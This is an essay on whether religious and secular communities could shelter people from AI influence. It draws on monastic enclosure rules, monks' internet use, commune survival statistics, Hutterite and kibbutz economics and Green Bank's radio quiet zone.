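Enclosure is the rule that limits who and what may pass in and out of a monastery. Benedict wants the site to have water, a mill, a garden and workshops if possible, so that monks have no reason to roam. He puts a sensible old man at the door as porter, someone who can take a message, bring back an answer and stay at his post. Monks welcome guests warmly, and the abbot himself pours water over their hands, but guests have a separate kitchen. A monk who meets a guest may only greet him, ask for a blessing and explain that he isn't allowed to talk.

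Under Benedict's Rule, a monk may not exchange letters or small presents with anybody, including his parents, unless the abbot agrees. When he comes back from a journey, he asks the others to pray for him in case he has seen or heard something bad. He must not tell them what he saw or heard, because Benedict thought such reports did the greatest harm.

Because these rules restrict messages and conversations rather than devices, they still apply to new technology. Typing questions to a chatbot is close enough to exchanging letters that an abbot could forbid it without a new rule. The ban on bringing back news would also cover a monk who repeats something he learned from a taxi driver's phone, which a list of approved devices would miss. The Gur rabbis' ban on dialogue has the same advantage. But Benedict also relied on everyone using the same door, where a porter could hold back letters, and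 a porter cannot intercept messages sent to a phone in a monk's pocket.

### The Vatican's rules for nuns

Papal enclosure, the strictest form for nuns, dates from 1298. The nuns live within the walls, and outsiders may enter only for good reason. A priest may enter to visit the sick, for example, or a workman to do a job that the nuns lack the skill for. Under the Vatican's older rules, *Verbi Sponsa* (1999), the superior of a monastery could approve routine absences, such as those for medical treatment, but for other serious reasons she could let a nun out for a week at most. A longer absence required the bishop's permission, or usually the Holy See's if it exceeded three months.

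The Vatican's *Cor Orans* moved most of these decisions to the nuns themselves. A superior can now approve an absence of up to a year. She needs her council's consent for anything over 15 days, and for the longer absences she must also hear the bishop's opinion, though he has no veto. The head of a federation, a group of related monasteries, can then allow a nun to live outside for two more years while keeping her vows, and any further extension has to come from Rome.

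The rules on media have loosened as well. In 1999 nuns could use radio and television only on particular religious occasions, and the internet, mobile phones and fax machines only for work or for exchanging information. In *Vultum Dei Quaerere* (2016), Pope Francis accepted that digital media could help with training and necessary communication, but wrote that digital culture has a decisive influence on how people think, including in contemplative communities. *Cor Orans* leaves the details to each monastery's chapter, the assembly of its full members, which writes them into a plan of community life. The nuns are supposed to limit both the amount and the kind of information they receive. A small chapter discussing which tools to admit is similar to an Amish council, except that Rome can overrule it.

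One reason for caution in the 1999 rules, dropped from the later ones, was that media have a stronger effect on people who are used to silence. The Vatican offered no evidence for this, but it is plausible, and it would matter a good deal for a sanctuary. Someone who hears one outside voice a month may think about it far more carefully than someone who hears two hundred a day, or may have less practice at resisting it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in people who were online enough to join a paid survey, and nobody has run the same experiment with nuns.

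### How monks and nuns use the internet

Practice varies more than the rules suggest. Isabelle Jonveaux, a sociologist of religion, has done fieldwork in European and African monasteries for two decades. Her article *Internet in the Monastery* (in a journal issue edited by Rota, Krüger and colleagues, 2019) describes nearly all Catholic monasteries as online, with monks more so than nuns. French monks usually share a computer room, where anybody can see who has been browsing for an hour. In many French monasteries, the abbot cuts the connection from the last prayers of the day until morning. In Austria, almost all monks have internet access in their cells, and almost all have mobile phones.

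Jonveaux's *Facebook as a monastic place?* traces the difference between Austrian and French monasteries to the 18th century. Emperor Joseph II threatened to close Austrian monasteries that did nothing useful for society, so their monks took on schools and parishes, and they now need email for this work. His demand in the 1780s therefore still partly determines whether an Austrian monk can use a chatbot in his room. French monasteries lost their lands in the Revolution, and those that returned in the 19th century modelled themselves on a romantic idea of the Middle Ages and supported themselves by making goods.

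Communication with outsiders was once a communal matter in monasteries. Until the 1960s the abbot or novice master commonly read a monk's letters before passing them on, and many women's monasteries still share a single email address. Individual accounts have changed this for the men. Jonveaux found that 50 Austrian and German monks and nuns on Facebook averaged 733 friends, compared with a usual number of about 130. One Cistercian got 231 likes for announcing that he would be offline for a few days. Jonveaux has also received emails from monks at two in the morning.

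Some monks set their own limits. A young Cistercian at Heiligenkreuz in Austria tries to spend no more than thirty minutes a day online and gives up Facebook on the three days a week when his community eats no meat. But monks and nuns in both countries told Jonveaux that the internet was harder to give up than meat. If people who fast routinely and have promised lifelong discipline find it this hard, a sanctuary probably can't rely on willpower alone.

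In October 2025, more than a hundred monks and other members of religious orders spent a day discussing the internet at Sant'Anselmo, the Benedictine college in Rome. Jonveaux told them that access was shifting steadily from shared computers to smartphones, according to a report from the Benedictine order (OSB), *Day of Formation at Sant'Anselmo Explores Monastic Use of the Internet* (2025). In another discussion that OSB published, a Father Luke described younger members as "surgically attached to their phones". Smartphones remove the visibility of a computer room, where the community can see what its members are doing without anyone having to inform on anyone.

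### Chatbots in the cell

*Cor Orans* predates chatbots, but its wording is broad enough for a chapter to allow them for information, training or work. In *Question on the Use of AI for Writing in Religion and Spirituality*, Sister Laurel (2026), a contemplative who blogs about life as a hermit, writes that she had decided to avoid AI "like the plague". In January 2026, when she had been ill and was struggling with a book, she tried ChatGPT and was surprised by how good it was. She nicknamed it Geppetto because it seemed to her like a person.

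The hermit kept her resolution until she was unwell and behind with her work, which is when most people would give way. A hermit has no chapter to consult and no shared computer room where others would see her. A nun living in a community might have had to ask for permission in the same position, and the person she asked might have offered to help with the book.

Sister Laurel was answering a reader who had heard that Pope Leo XIV did not want priests to write their homilies with AI. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the Pope compared the brain to a muscle that dies without use. This resembles the Haredi argument that the labour of Torah study is part of what makes it holy, and it applies at least as well to a nun's slow reading of scripture. Some parts of the Church have gone further and made rules. According to The Pillar's *How are dioceses handling AI policies*, employees of the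 Diocese of Biloxi may use AI only with their supervisor's express authorisation, roughly as Benedict required monks to get permission for letters.

Some monasteries outside the Catholic Church have adopted AI. Bogdanovski's *AI Jesus?* reports that Tuman, a 14th-century Orthodox monastery in Serbia, launched a chatbot called Tumanko in September 2025. It received over 800,000 interactions in its first 24 hours, and its servers crashed. Tumanko is for the public and provides only information about the church and its history.

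Bhutan's experiment goes further into monastic life. TrendWatching's *Bhutan's monks and nuns use AI chatbot trained on ancient Buddhist texts* describes a six-month trial of BuddhaBot Plus with 200 monks and nuns, who would also help write the guidelines for its use. The country's monastic body expected to extend it to all monks and nuns by 2027. In *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, Travagnin (2026) finds that monastics in East Asia have adopted AI pragmatically and are letting it influence their study and spiritual practice.

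A chatbot trained on ancient texts seems unlikely to bring much of the modern world into a monastery, but it could make residents' beliefs more alike over time, even without introducing any foreign ideas. The chatbot selects which text answers a question, and two hundred people who would once have asked different teachers may all start asking it instead.

### Lasting without births

Monks and nuns have no children, so the birth term in the formula for Amish growth is zero for them, and their orders depend on recruits. In the long run, the size of an order is the number of people who join each year and stay, multiplied by the number of years they stay. Austria's Benedictine congregation had six novices across 14 communities in 2017–18. If a novitiate lasts about a year and every novice then stays for 40 years, six a year would eventually support 240 monks, or about 17 per community. That would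 be enough, but some novices leave, and about two years earlier the congregation had only one. One a year would support 40 monks, or about three per community.

The number of contemplative nuns worldwide fell from about 55,000 in 2000 to 43,000 in 2014, according to the Catholic Herald, and Catholic News Agency (2018) put it at nearly 38,000. If the counts are comparable, the decline sped up from a little under 2% a year to about 3%. At 3% a year, there would be roughly 30,000 now.

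The recruits have changed as well. At Kremsmünster, an Austrian abbey with its own school, 21 of the 23 monks over 65 had been pupils there, but only one of the ten youngest had. Young people who want to be monks now tend to look for a monastery online, so one that stayed off the internet altogether might get no applicants. They also join one at a time, and Jonveaux writes that a novice may be the only one in his whole congregation. Such a novice would find a chatbot easier to reach than another novice. An Austrian monk has argued that video calls with other young monks keep isolated novices from looking for company outside the order.

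For a sanctuary, though, recruiting adults has one advantage over raising children, because each new monk has lived in the host society for twenty or thirty years and knows what people there think. An Amish district has to learn this from customers and drivers.

Individual monasteries fail fairly often. Monastic life has lasted some 1,500 years in the West partly because the orders can close one house and start another, and *Cor Orans* sets out how. A new women's monastery needs at least five nuns to start and depends on its founders for up to 15 years. It becomes independent when it has eight nuns in solemn vows, most of them not elderly, and enough income to support itself. If it later shrinks to five, it loses the right to elect its own superior, and the Holy See may put it under a stronger monastery or close it. If it closes, the remaining nuns move elsewhere and its property generally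 goes with them. The Vatican also forbids monasteries to bring in candidates from abroad purely to stay open. A sanctuary founded as a single settlement would have no other house to take in its remaining members if it failed.

Monasteries also need money from outside. Medieval monasteries lived largely on endowments of land, which gave them independence until a government took the land away. Benedict expected monks to sell what they made, at slightly less than the going price to guard against greed. Keur Moussa, an abbey in Senegal, makes the kora, a West African string instrument. By October 2014 it had sold 740 in France and only 340 in Senegal, where few people could afford one. Monks were better prepared than most people to stay indoors during the pandemic, but they still needed visitors. Irvine (2021), who studied an English Benedictine monastery during that time, describes how badly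 COVID-19 disrupted the monasteries' economic and spiritual ties with the people around them.

### What the Cistercians changed and what they left alone

In 1098 Robert, the abbot of Molesme in Burgundy, left with about twenty monks to start again at Cîteaux, from which the Cistercians take their name. Molesme's customs resembled those of Cluny, the grandest monastery in France, where monks spent much of the day singing services and lived on rents, tithes and the labour of peasants. Robert's followers found little support for such customs in the text of the Rule. They shortened the services, went back to working with their hands, wore undyed wool and refused income from tithes and serfs. They also departed from the Rule by declining to take in children, which Benedict had allowed. Cluny's abbot, Peter the Venerable, defended his monastery against Cistercian criticism and then tightened some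 of its customs.

This was a serious correction by people who had lived under the old customs for years. It helped that they had a written text to hold the customs against, which an Amish district with an unwritten Ordnung mostly lacks. They could also walk out and still be monks. A dissenter who can found another house next door, with the Church's permission, doesn't have to choose between his conscience and his vocation. (The Pope did order Robert back to Molesme, and some of the monks went with him, but the rest stayed.)

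The reformers did not change the vows, the Pope's authority or the faith itself. Even their refusal of serfs rested on precedent. According to the order's early account of its founding, they found no sign in the Rule or in the story of Benedict's life that he had owned peasants. They did not argue that owning peasants was wrong. Benedict had ruled that a freeborn monk should not rank above one who had been a slave, but he raised no objection to slavery outside the monastery. Reformers who argue mainly from a founder's text will tend to correct departures from it and keep the founder's own mistakes. The Vatican more or less adopted this approach as a principle in 1999, when it wrote that renewal is genuine if it "restores its original splendour".

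Monasteries also change without anyone arguing for the change. Boucherie, reviewing a book by Jonveaux, cites her claim that asceticism, the practice of self-denial, has declined among monks. In *Asceticism*, Jonveaux asked an old abbot whether he was an ascetic, and he said no, as if the idea were a mistake. The monks may have concluded that harsh penance did them little good, or they may have gradually followed the wider society without deciding to. As with the Amish bishop who ended up with a website, it is hard to tell from outside.

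A monk who reaches a more radical conclusion usually has to leave. Michael Sattler, a Benedictine at St Peter's in the Black Forest and probably its prior, gave up monastic life in the 1520s and joined the Anabaptists. In 1527 he drafted the Schleitheim Confession, a statement on adult baptism and separation from the world that the Amish still honour. Catholic authorities executed him that year. Sattler may well have learned in the monastery to read scripture closely enough to use it against monasticism. But Reformation ideas and a peasant revolt had reached the region by the time he left, so his case is poor evidence that an insulated group will question its foundations without outside influence.

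### Obedience

A promise of obedience is hard to reconcile with thinking for oneself. Benedict's monks "no longer live by their own judgment" and carry out an order as promptly as if God had given it. A monk given an impossible task may patiently explain the problem at a suitable moment, but he must obey if the abbot insists. He may not defend another monk whom the abbot or anyone else is correcting, which makes it difficult for a dissenting minority to form. He must also tell his spiritual father about wrongful thoughts as soon as they come, which presumably include doubts.

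Benedict did include some ways to correct an abbot. Before any important decision, the abbot must call all the monks together and hear their advice, because God often shows the better course to the younger ones. If a visiting monk criticises the monastery reasonably and humbly, the abbot should consider whether God sent him for that purpose. And if a corrupt community elects an abbot who will go along with its ways, the bishop, neighbouring abbots or local Christians must stop it. The last two safeguards depend on outsiders, so although Benedict worried about what monks might hear on a journey, he evidently didn't trust a closed monastery to notice its own faults.

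Monks often say that obedience frees their attention. A man who does not choose his clothes, meals, work or the hour he gets up has much less to want or argue about, and can give his mind to God. Secular reflection could benefit in the same way. People consult AI assistants about what to cook, what to buy and how to answer an email, and a fixed timetable with shared meals would remove many of those occasions.

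Benedict also warned about what happens to monks without an abbot. He despised the sarabaites, who lived in twos and threes under no rule, because they called whatever they liked holy and whatever they disliked forbidden. A few friends who withdrew from AI to think freely could easily do the same, with nobody in a position to point it out.

Both arguments support obeying a superior about the timetable better than they support obeying him about what to conclude. An abbot can decide when everyone gets up without deciding what they should think about war, and a group of self-satisfied friends would benefit more from a visitor free to criticise them than from a superior they had promised to obey. Benedict did not separate the two kinds of obedience, because for him giving up one's own will was much of the purpose of monastic life, but a sanctuary for moral reflection would have to separate them.

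Obedience also gives outside influence a direct route to the monks through the abbot. He usually has more contact with the world than anyone else in the house, because he deals with the bishop, the bank and the post, and he also gives the talks. If he drafted them with a chatbot, any slant in its answers could reach monks who believed that listening to him was listening to God, even if they had never used a computer.

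## Communal colonies and communes: which ones lasted

The Amish, the Haredim and the monastic orders all survived, so communes are a better guide to why such groups fail. A commune is a group of mostly unrelated people who choose to live together for a shared ideal, often with much of their property in common. Americans founded many in the 19th century, some religious and some secular. Most collapsed, and historians know roughly when they began and ended. No such records exist for groups that avoid AI, so the communes' survival rate is the closest available base rate.

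### How long communes lived

Stephan and Stephan (1973) counted 143 communes that had operated between 1776 and 1900. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) reports that 63% of the religious communes in that count lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. If the risk of collapse was the same every year, it was about 4.5% a year for religious communes and 16% for secular ones.

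The anthropologist Richard Sosis found a similar gap in 2000, using a historian's catalogue of 200 American communes. In any given year, a secular commune was up to four times as likely to dissolve as a religious one.

Sosis suspected that religion helped communes last because it required sacrifices. On this theory, rituals and taboos promote cooperation because only committed people will put up with them. Sosis and Bressler tested this in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using historical data on the constraints and rituals that 83 of the 19th-century communes imposed. They counted rules of 22 kinds, on matters such as food, possessions, marriage and communication with outsiders. The religious communes had more than twice as many of these rules as the secular ones. Religious communes with more rules lasted longer, but the number of rules made no detectable difference to how long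 secular communes lasted.

Sosis's explanation is that demanding rules work only if members regard them as sacred. Someone who believes God forbids coffee has no reason to reconsider the ban, whereas a secular commune has to justify it with an argument that members can question at any time. Bader and colleagues describe a related idea from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge. A religious commune promises its main reward in the next life, so a bad harvest does not disprove the promise, while a secular commune promises a better life now, and members can see whether they are getting it.

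The data are too limited to settle whether strict rules helped communes last. Sosis and Bressler could use only communes that had left decent records, and a commune that broke up after one winter probably left few. A commune that lasted fifty years also had more time to add rules, so its age may partly explain how many it had. Several of the longest-lived religious communes consisted of German immigrants who had crossed the Atlantic together, and they might have stayed together for that reason alone. Because the secular communes had few demanding rules, nobody knows how a very strict secular one would have done.

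The evidence on modern communes is less clear. Bader and colleagues took 550 communes from a directory and established whether 454 of them survived from 1995 to 2000. Of these, 85 (19%) had disbanded. If the 96 they couldn't trace had all disbanded too, the figure would be 33%. One disbanded commune in Colorado blamed "improper leadership", too much "transient energy" and the lack of any procedure for handling conflict.

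Religious communes survived more often, by 86% to 78%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Bader and colleagues allowed for size, age, land ownership and several other features. Communes that owned their land had two and a half times the odds of surviving. Doubling a commune's membership raised its odds by about 39%. (Bader and colleagues' own text puts the effect of size at 60% for every 1% of extra members, which misreads a coefficient on a logarithm.)

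Religion may still matter. Religious communes had about one and a half times the odds of lasting, and with complete enough data for only 233 communes, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. Adjusting for age would also hide part of any effect, because if religion helps communes last, religious communes will tend to be older. The sample also excluded Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which have some of the longest records of survival. But a secular group that owns its land and has a few dozen members seems to have a decent chance of surviving five years.

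### Why strict rules might help

The best-known explanation of why rules that demand sacrifice help communities comes from the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who developed it for churches in the early 1990s. Members of a congregation provide many of its benefits to one another, such as good singing, visits to the sick or help after a fire. Every member can enjoy these benefits, including free riders, who don't do their share of the work. If there are many free riders, the benefits shrink and the hard workers lose interest.

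McBride (2014) explains in *Why Churches Need Free-riders* that a church cannot easily measure effort or expel everyone who contributes little. But it can see what people wear, eat and drink, so it makes rules about those. The rules make life outside the group less rewarding, which gives members more reason to put their time into the group. They also deter less committed people, who find the rules more of a burden.

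Suppose, for example, that four households each have ten spare hours a week. An hour of outside work earns a household $20. An hour of work for the group produces $40 worth of help, which all four share equally, so the household that does the work gets only $10 of it. If everyone works for the group, each household gets $400 worth of help a week, twice what it could earn alone. But any one household would do better by working outside while the other three worked for the group, because it would get $300 worth of help and $200 in wages, a total of $500.

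Now the group adopts rules on dress, food and entertainment that cost each household the equivalent of $50 a week. The rules also forbid most of what money can buy, so an hour's wage from outside work is worth only $8 to a member.

| What a household does | Without rules | With rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works for the group, like the other three | $400 | $350 |
| Works outside while the other three work for the group | $500 | $330 |
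| Does not belong and works outside | $200 | $200 |

With the rules in place, members no longer gain by free riding, and they are still much better off than outsiders. Someone who hates the rules, so that following them costs $250 a week instead of $50, would get at most $150 as a member and so stays away. Each remaining member is $50 a week worse off than if they could all have trusted one another without the rules.

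If outside wages rise to $30 an hour, an hour's wage is worth $12 to a member under the same rules. Free riding then brings in $370, again more than working for the group does. The group has to tighten its rules, or its members will drift into outside jobs.

Berman (1999), in *Subsidized Sacrifice*, uses this last step to explain the origins of ultra-Orthodox Judaism. In the 19th century, Jews in much of Europe gained the freedom to live and work among gentiles. Many relaxed their observance or gave it up, as an economist would expect, but the ultra-Orthodox became stricter than their grandparents had been. Berman sees their communities as clubs for mutual insurance, with free loans, visitors for every sick member and help in finding a spouse. In his account, when the outside world began to offer more, these clubs had to make it harder for members to belong while also taking part in life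 outside.

Berman explains long yeshiva study in a similar way, as a sacrifice that proves a man's commitment. In the 1990s Haredi men in Israel studied full-time until the age of 40 on average, well beyond what most needed to avoid the army, while Haredi men abroad rarely continued past 25. Berman blames Israeli subsidies, because when the state pays a man to study, he has to study for longer to prove the same commitment.

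His evidence comes from Shas, which Sephardi Haredim founded in 1984 and which soon won state money for its own schools and yeshivas. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the share of Sephardi Haredi men of working age in full-time study rose from 38% to 54%. Among Ashkenazi Haredim, whose subsidies grew less sharply, it rose from 47% to 54%. This fits the theory, but Sephardi ultra-Orthodoxy was a young movement copying the habits of the Ashkenazi yeshivas, and it might have caught up without the money.

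McBride objects to the model because strict churches have plenty of free riders and even seek them out. About 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach from door to door, and a similar number of people attend meetings without preaching. Mormon bishops send visitors to members they know contribute little. McBride thinks churches do this because commitment grows with practice, so a free rider may later become a committed member. Groups as strict as the Amish and the Hasidim can keep outsiders away because they have their own children to invest in. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, points out that the model explains groups that demand extreme sacrifice or none well, but does badly with those that demand a moderate amount, which must include most ordinary churches.

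The survey figures McBride gives from the late 1980s also only partly fit the theory. Members of strict churches donated 3.4% of their income on average, and members of other churches 2.2%. But Jehovah's Witnesses, who preach door to door, gave only 2.0%, less than Presbyterians. They may contribute time instead, and the sample included only 29 of them.

### Hutterite colonies

The Hutterites are Anabaptists, like the Amish, but they have owned everything in common since 1528, with two long lapses. When about 1,300 of them moved from Russia to the Dakota Territory in the 1870s, some 400 settled in colonies and the rest farmed independently. Most of the independent farmers ended up in Mennonite churches. The colonists have around 50,000 descendants living in more than 500 colonies across the United States and Canada. Both groups started with the same faith, language and history, so the split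 is about as close to an experiment on communal living as history offers. However, the families who chose the colonies were presumably keener on communal living to begin with.

A Hutterite colony seldom grows far beyond 150 people. *Hutterites' agricultural contributions in South Dakota* (Tittel, 2026) describes a visit to Spring Valley Colony, which has slightly fewer. Before it gets too big, a colony buys land, builds houses and barns, and divides. Traditionally, the minister makes two balanced lists of families, everyone packs, and they draw lots to decide which half leaves. Colonies split partly because a large one runs out of responsible jobs. Peaceful Societies, a University of North Carolina website, describes a colony with roughly 50 posts, from the wood shop to the canola crusher, where each operation has its own manager. Young men with nothing to manage are more likely to get bored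 and quarrel.

Splitting a colony is expensive. One that grew as fast as the Amish would double from 75 people to 150 in about 22 years, so each generation would have to pay for a complete new village, which is a good reason to farm with the best machinery available. In Amish America's *An interview with Manitoba Hutterite Linda Maendel*, Maendel says that most of her colony's barns, tractors and shops are computerised, and that the colony uses GPS, mobile phones and the internet.

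For a long time the colonies controlled media mainly through the common purse. Members earn no wages, so anything a colony refused to buy was hard to get. Christianity Today's *Hutterites ambivalent about cell phones* describes how this control broke down in one colony in the 2000s. The colony owned six phones for business, but relatives and friends who had left often offered to pay the monthly bill for those still at home. According to Peaceful Societies, a young woman named Elsie Wipf, whose father was her colony's preacher, sent hundreds of messages a month from a phone she kept in her skirt. She sent some while weeding beets, and most went to other people in the colony.

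At that time nearly all colonies banned the internet. The bans have since given way to supervision closer to ordinary parenting. By 2015, one colony near Spokane had filters on its school computers and on most personal ones. The Spokesman-Review reports that phones were harder to check and that checking them could invade privacy, so adults tried to teach young people to use them sensibly. In June 2026, about 320 pupils from 13 Manitoba colonies attended a safety day whose 15 stations covered online safety as well as farm machinery, chemicals and guns (Smith, 2026, *Hutterite students take crash course on safety*).

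Rules still vary between colonies. Some let only their officials have smartphones, while others give them to teenagers from age 15 with limited internet access. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia, most young people who left the colonies used to come back, but this may be changing as they see more of the outside world through technology. John Hofer, the minister of White Lake Colony, says in *Some Hutterites view technology as a necessary evil* that he is very scared his young people will be misled. Colonies can't do much to limit chatbot use through the common purse, since members who already have phones can use chatbots for free.

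Common ownership still strongly discourages Hutterites from leaving their colonies. In the 1960s several members of Interlake Colony in Manitoba converted to the Radio Church of God, an American church that spread its teaching through broadcasts and a magazine. The colony expelled them, and they sued for a share of its property. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were owed nothing, because they had agreed on joining that everything belonged to the colony. A Hutterite who changes his mind about religion can therefore lose his home, job and savings together. This risk helps the colony survive, but it also discourages doubt, much as a nun's loss of her property does.

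### The kibbutz

The kibbutzim are Israeli communes, most of them secular and socialist. The first was founded in 1910, and about 270 remain. For decades a kibbutz gave its factory manager and its dishwasher roughly the same allowance, and it owned the houses they lived in. Most have now given up equal sharing.

Equal sharing in a kibbutz benefits people who would earn little elsewhere but costs an engineer a lot of money. The economist Ran Abramitzky studied this problem in *The Limits of Equality* (2008) and later work. Using individual records that link the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995, he found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. People who joined tended to have earned less than others before they came. As Israeli employers began to pay more for skills, the members the kibbutz most needed had to give up more income to stay.

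Shared wealth kept many kibbutz members from leaving. Those who left could not take a share of the houses, land and factories, so leaving a rich kibbutz was costly even for an engineer. This incentive to stay weakened in the 1980s. The kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while inflation was reducing the real value of their debts. When the government brought inflation under control in 1985, real interest rates rose sharply, and the movement was left with more than $4 billion in debt.

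The crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, which let Abramitzky compare them. Those that lost more of their wealth were more likely to abandon equal sharing afterwards, and the more ideologically committed ones tended to keep it longer. The comparison isn't perfect, because badly run kibbutzim may have borrowed the most, and bad management could have pushed members towards reform anyway. Still, it suggests that for most kibbutzim, conviction alone wasn't enough to preserve equal sharing after they lost their wealth.

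Few kibbutzim closed. A typical reformed kibbutz lets members keep much of what they earn and taxes them to support those who earn least. It has given up the equal sharing of income that once defined it, but anyone who judges communities by how long they last would still count it as a success. A sanctuary could likewise survive as a village after its members stop avoiding AI.

Sosis has pointed out that the religious kibbutzim, a small minority, came through the debt crisis in fairly good shape. He and a colleague also ran an experiment with kibbutz members. Two members of the same kibbutz, anonymous to each other, each decided how much to take from an envelope containing 100 shekels. If their requests totaled more than 100, they got nothing. Otherwise the experimenters increased whatever was left by half and divided it equally between them. Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members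 of secular ones, and men who regularly prayed together took the least. Women on religious kibbutzim, who have no duty to pray in a group, took more than the men.

This seems to come more from regularly doing something together than from belief, although cooperative men may also be more likely to attend prayers. If the shared activity is what matters, a secular group might get some of the benefit from its own ritual. But the secular kibbutzim ate together every day for decades, and Bader and colleagues found that how often American communes shared meals had no significant effect on whether they survived.

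### A commune whose only shared aim is to avoid AI

A secular sanctuary would have most of the disadvantages of a 19th-century secular commune. Its central belief would be something like "AI distorts moral judgement", which members might reasonably drop if the evidence went against it. A church can protect its rules by treating them as sacred, but a sanctuary meant for rethinking moral views would defeat its purpose if it put one of those views beyond question.

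A sanctuary from AI would also have few benefits to share. Haredi communities lend their members money and find them spouses, whereas a person can avoid AI alone. The group could add the company of other people who also think without AI. A free rider could undermine this by secretly consulting a chatbot and repeating its arguments, and nobody would notice. The group would probably need rules that are easier to observe, such as a ban on private phones, as a proxy for the rule against using AI. It would also need to give people other reasons to stay, perhaps by running a school or caring for its elderly members.

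Outside wages are likely to be a bigger problem for a sanctuary than they were for the kibbutz. If AI makes outside workers more productive and they share in the gains, the pay that members give up will rise each year, as it did for the four households when wages went from $20 to $30. Members with the best prospects elsewhere would tend to leave first. If they were also the members most willing to disagree, the quality of discussion would decline before the community's finances did.

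A rich donor could help by buying the land, which is one of the better things a founder can do, judging by Bader and colleagues' figures. Paying people to live there is riskier. Berman's argument about subsidies implies that a sacrifice is weak evidence of commitment when people are paid to make it, and a stipend would attract people who mainly wanted the money.

The methods that kept Hutterites and kibbutz engineers from leaving would also work in a sanctuary, but they would hide whether members still agreed with the project. It would be fairer to pay each person who leaves a sum that grows with their length of membership, enough for a deposit on a flat and some retraining. The sanctuary would lose people faster, and it would need a reserve because the total payments would be largest when many people left at once.

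Founders could also accept that most sanctuaries will be short-lived and start several. If ten sanctuaries each had the 17% chance of lasting ten years that Stephan and Stephan found for secular communes, and each succeeded or failed independently, there would be about an 84% chance that at least one lasted the decade. They would not be fully independent, though, since a jump in outside wages would tempt members of all ten to leave, much as the interest rates of 1985 hurt the whole kibbutz movement at once.

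## Disconnection without a shared religion: Green Bank, the Marubo and controlled trials

People join a commune because the idea appeals to them, and many who dislike Amish or Haredi life leave. Those who stay have usually trained for that life since childhood. If members of these communities are calmer or more attentive than their neighbours, the limits on technology may explain little of the difference.

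Selection affects almost any conclusion one might draw from the religious communities, because the members who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose a community's rules have no effect on attention, and its children average 50 on an attention test, the same as their neighbours' children. If the 15% who leave are the restless ones and average 33, the 85% who stay will average 53. A researcher comparing the remaining adults to their neighbours would wrongly attribute the three-point difference to the rules.

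A better test needs people who went without some technology for reasons unrelated to their character. In Green Bank, West Virginia, the government restricted residents' use of technology to protect astronomy. The Marubo, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, had little internet access because they lived in a remote area. Randomised trials deal with selection bias best because they assign people to disconnect by chance, but they last only weeks.

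### Green Bank

Radio telescopes detect faint waves from space, and a nearby transmitter on the same frequency can hide them. In 1958 the Federal Communications Commission and a federal committee on radio use created the National Radio Quiet Zone, about 13,000 square miles of West Virginia, Virginia and Maryland. It protects the observatory at Green Bank and a National Security Agency station at Sugar Grove. A state law adds stricter limits within ten miles of the telescopes.

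Residents had little say. The journalist Stephen Kurczy says in *IFLScience Meets* (Funnell, 2021) that the government took several families to court to get their farmland for the observatory, and that some people are still bitter. The rules caused little trouble at first. If a staticky radio or a sparking electric fence interfered with the telescopes, the observatory repaired it for free.

Wi-Fi was harder to deal with, though many outsiders believed the town had none. Kennedy (2019) wrote in *The Land Where the Internet Ends* that residents did without cellphones, Wi-Fi and microwave ovens. Kurczy, who has not owned a cellphone since 2009, went to Green Bank in 2017 hoping for "a kind of utopia". He learned that five years earlier the observatory had counted about 70 Wi-Fi hotspots within two miles of its telescopes. By 2021 there were nearly 200, in a community of about 250 people. One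 of the last families without Wi-Fi got it by accident, when their modem broke and the internet provider's only replacement created a hotspot automatically.

The penalties were always light. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Radio Astronomy Zoning Act*, someone who knowingly breaks the limits faces a $50 fine, plus $50 for each day they continue after the county prosecutor has sent written notice. A court can also order them to stop. Before any of this happens, the policy that Green Bank Observatory (2025) adopted requires staff to record the interference in their data, trace it, and visit the owner with a letter asking for cooperation. When several routers use the same frequency, staff have to find and silence every one of them to get a clean signal. As every household can see, making one household switch off therefore achieves little while its neighbours carry on.

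In 2025 the observatory lifted part of the ban. Residents within ten miles may now use Wi-Fi at 2.4 gigahertz, a common router frequency. The change began with the local school, the only one of the county's five without Wi-Fi, which agreed to switch its routers off after school hours. Director Anthony Remijan explained in a statement from Green Bank Observatory that people who followed the rules had gone without while others "did whatever they wanted". Unapproved routers had already spoiled 2.4 gigahertz for astronomy, so allowing it did relatively little further harm. In return, the observatory wants residents to turn off 5 and 6 gigahertz on their routers, but Stewart (2026) reports in *GBO modifies Wi-Fi restriction* that this is impossible on some models.

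Green Bank Observatory promised in its *WiFi in the “Quiet Zone” FAQs* that its own offices, dormitory and housing would have no Wi-Fi, but the policy that Remijan signed soon afterwards, in October 2025, allows 2.4 gigahertz Wi-Fi in one part of the site. The rules are still strict near the telescopes, where staff drive selected diesel vehicles and nobody may use a phone, a digital camera or a fitness tracker.

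Most of the 13,000-square-mile zone was never very quiet. The wider zone restricts only fixed transmitters such as phone masts, and hundreds of thousands of people live in it with Wi-Fi and mobile service, many without knowing it exists. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory administers the zone, and its *Spectrum Management Bi-Annual Report* (2026) counts 521 transmitter applications so far in the fiscal year. The observatory had approved about 75%, and the rest were waiting for more engineering information.

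The zone has still caused problems. Russell (2026), in *New Federal Study Finds a Path to Better Emergency Radio Coverage*, reports that emergency workers' hand-held radios work in only 13% of Pocahontas County, where Green Bank lies, while the national standard is 95%. Mountains are part of the cause, and the study concludes that new towers and dual-band radios could meet the standard without disturbing the telescopes. Neighbouring Pendleton County passed a resolution calling for the zone's "Dissolution" or total waivers. Smoot, in *Opposition to National Radio Quiet Zone intensifies*, reports that three more counties then passed their own resolutions.

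Despite its reputation, Green Bank is poor evidence about how people think when they are disconnected. Its rules have only ever restricted radio signals, not information, so a resident who followed them all could still have talked to a chatbot over an Ethernet cable.

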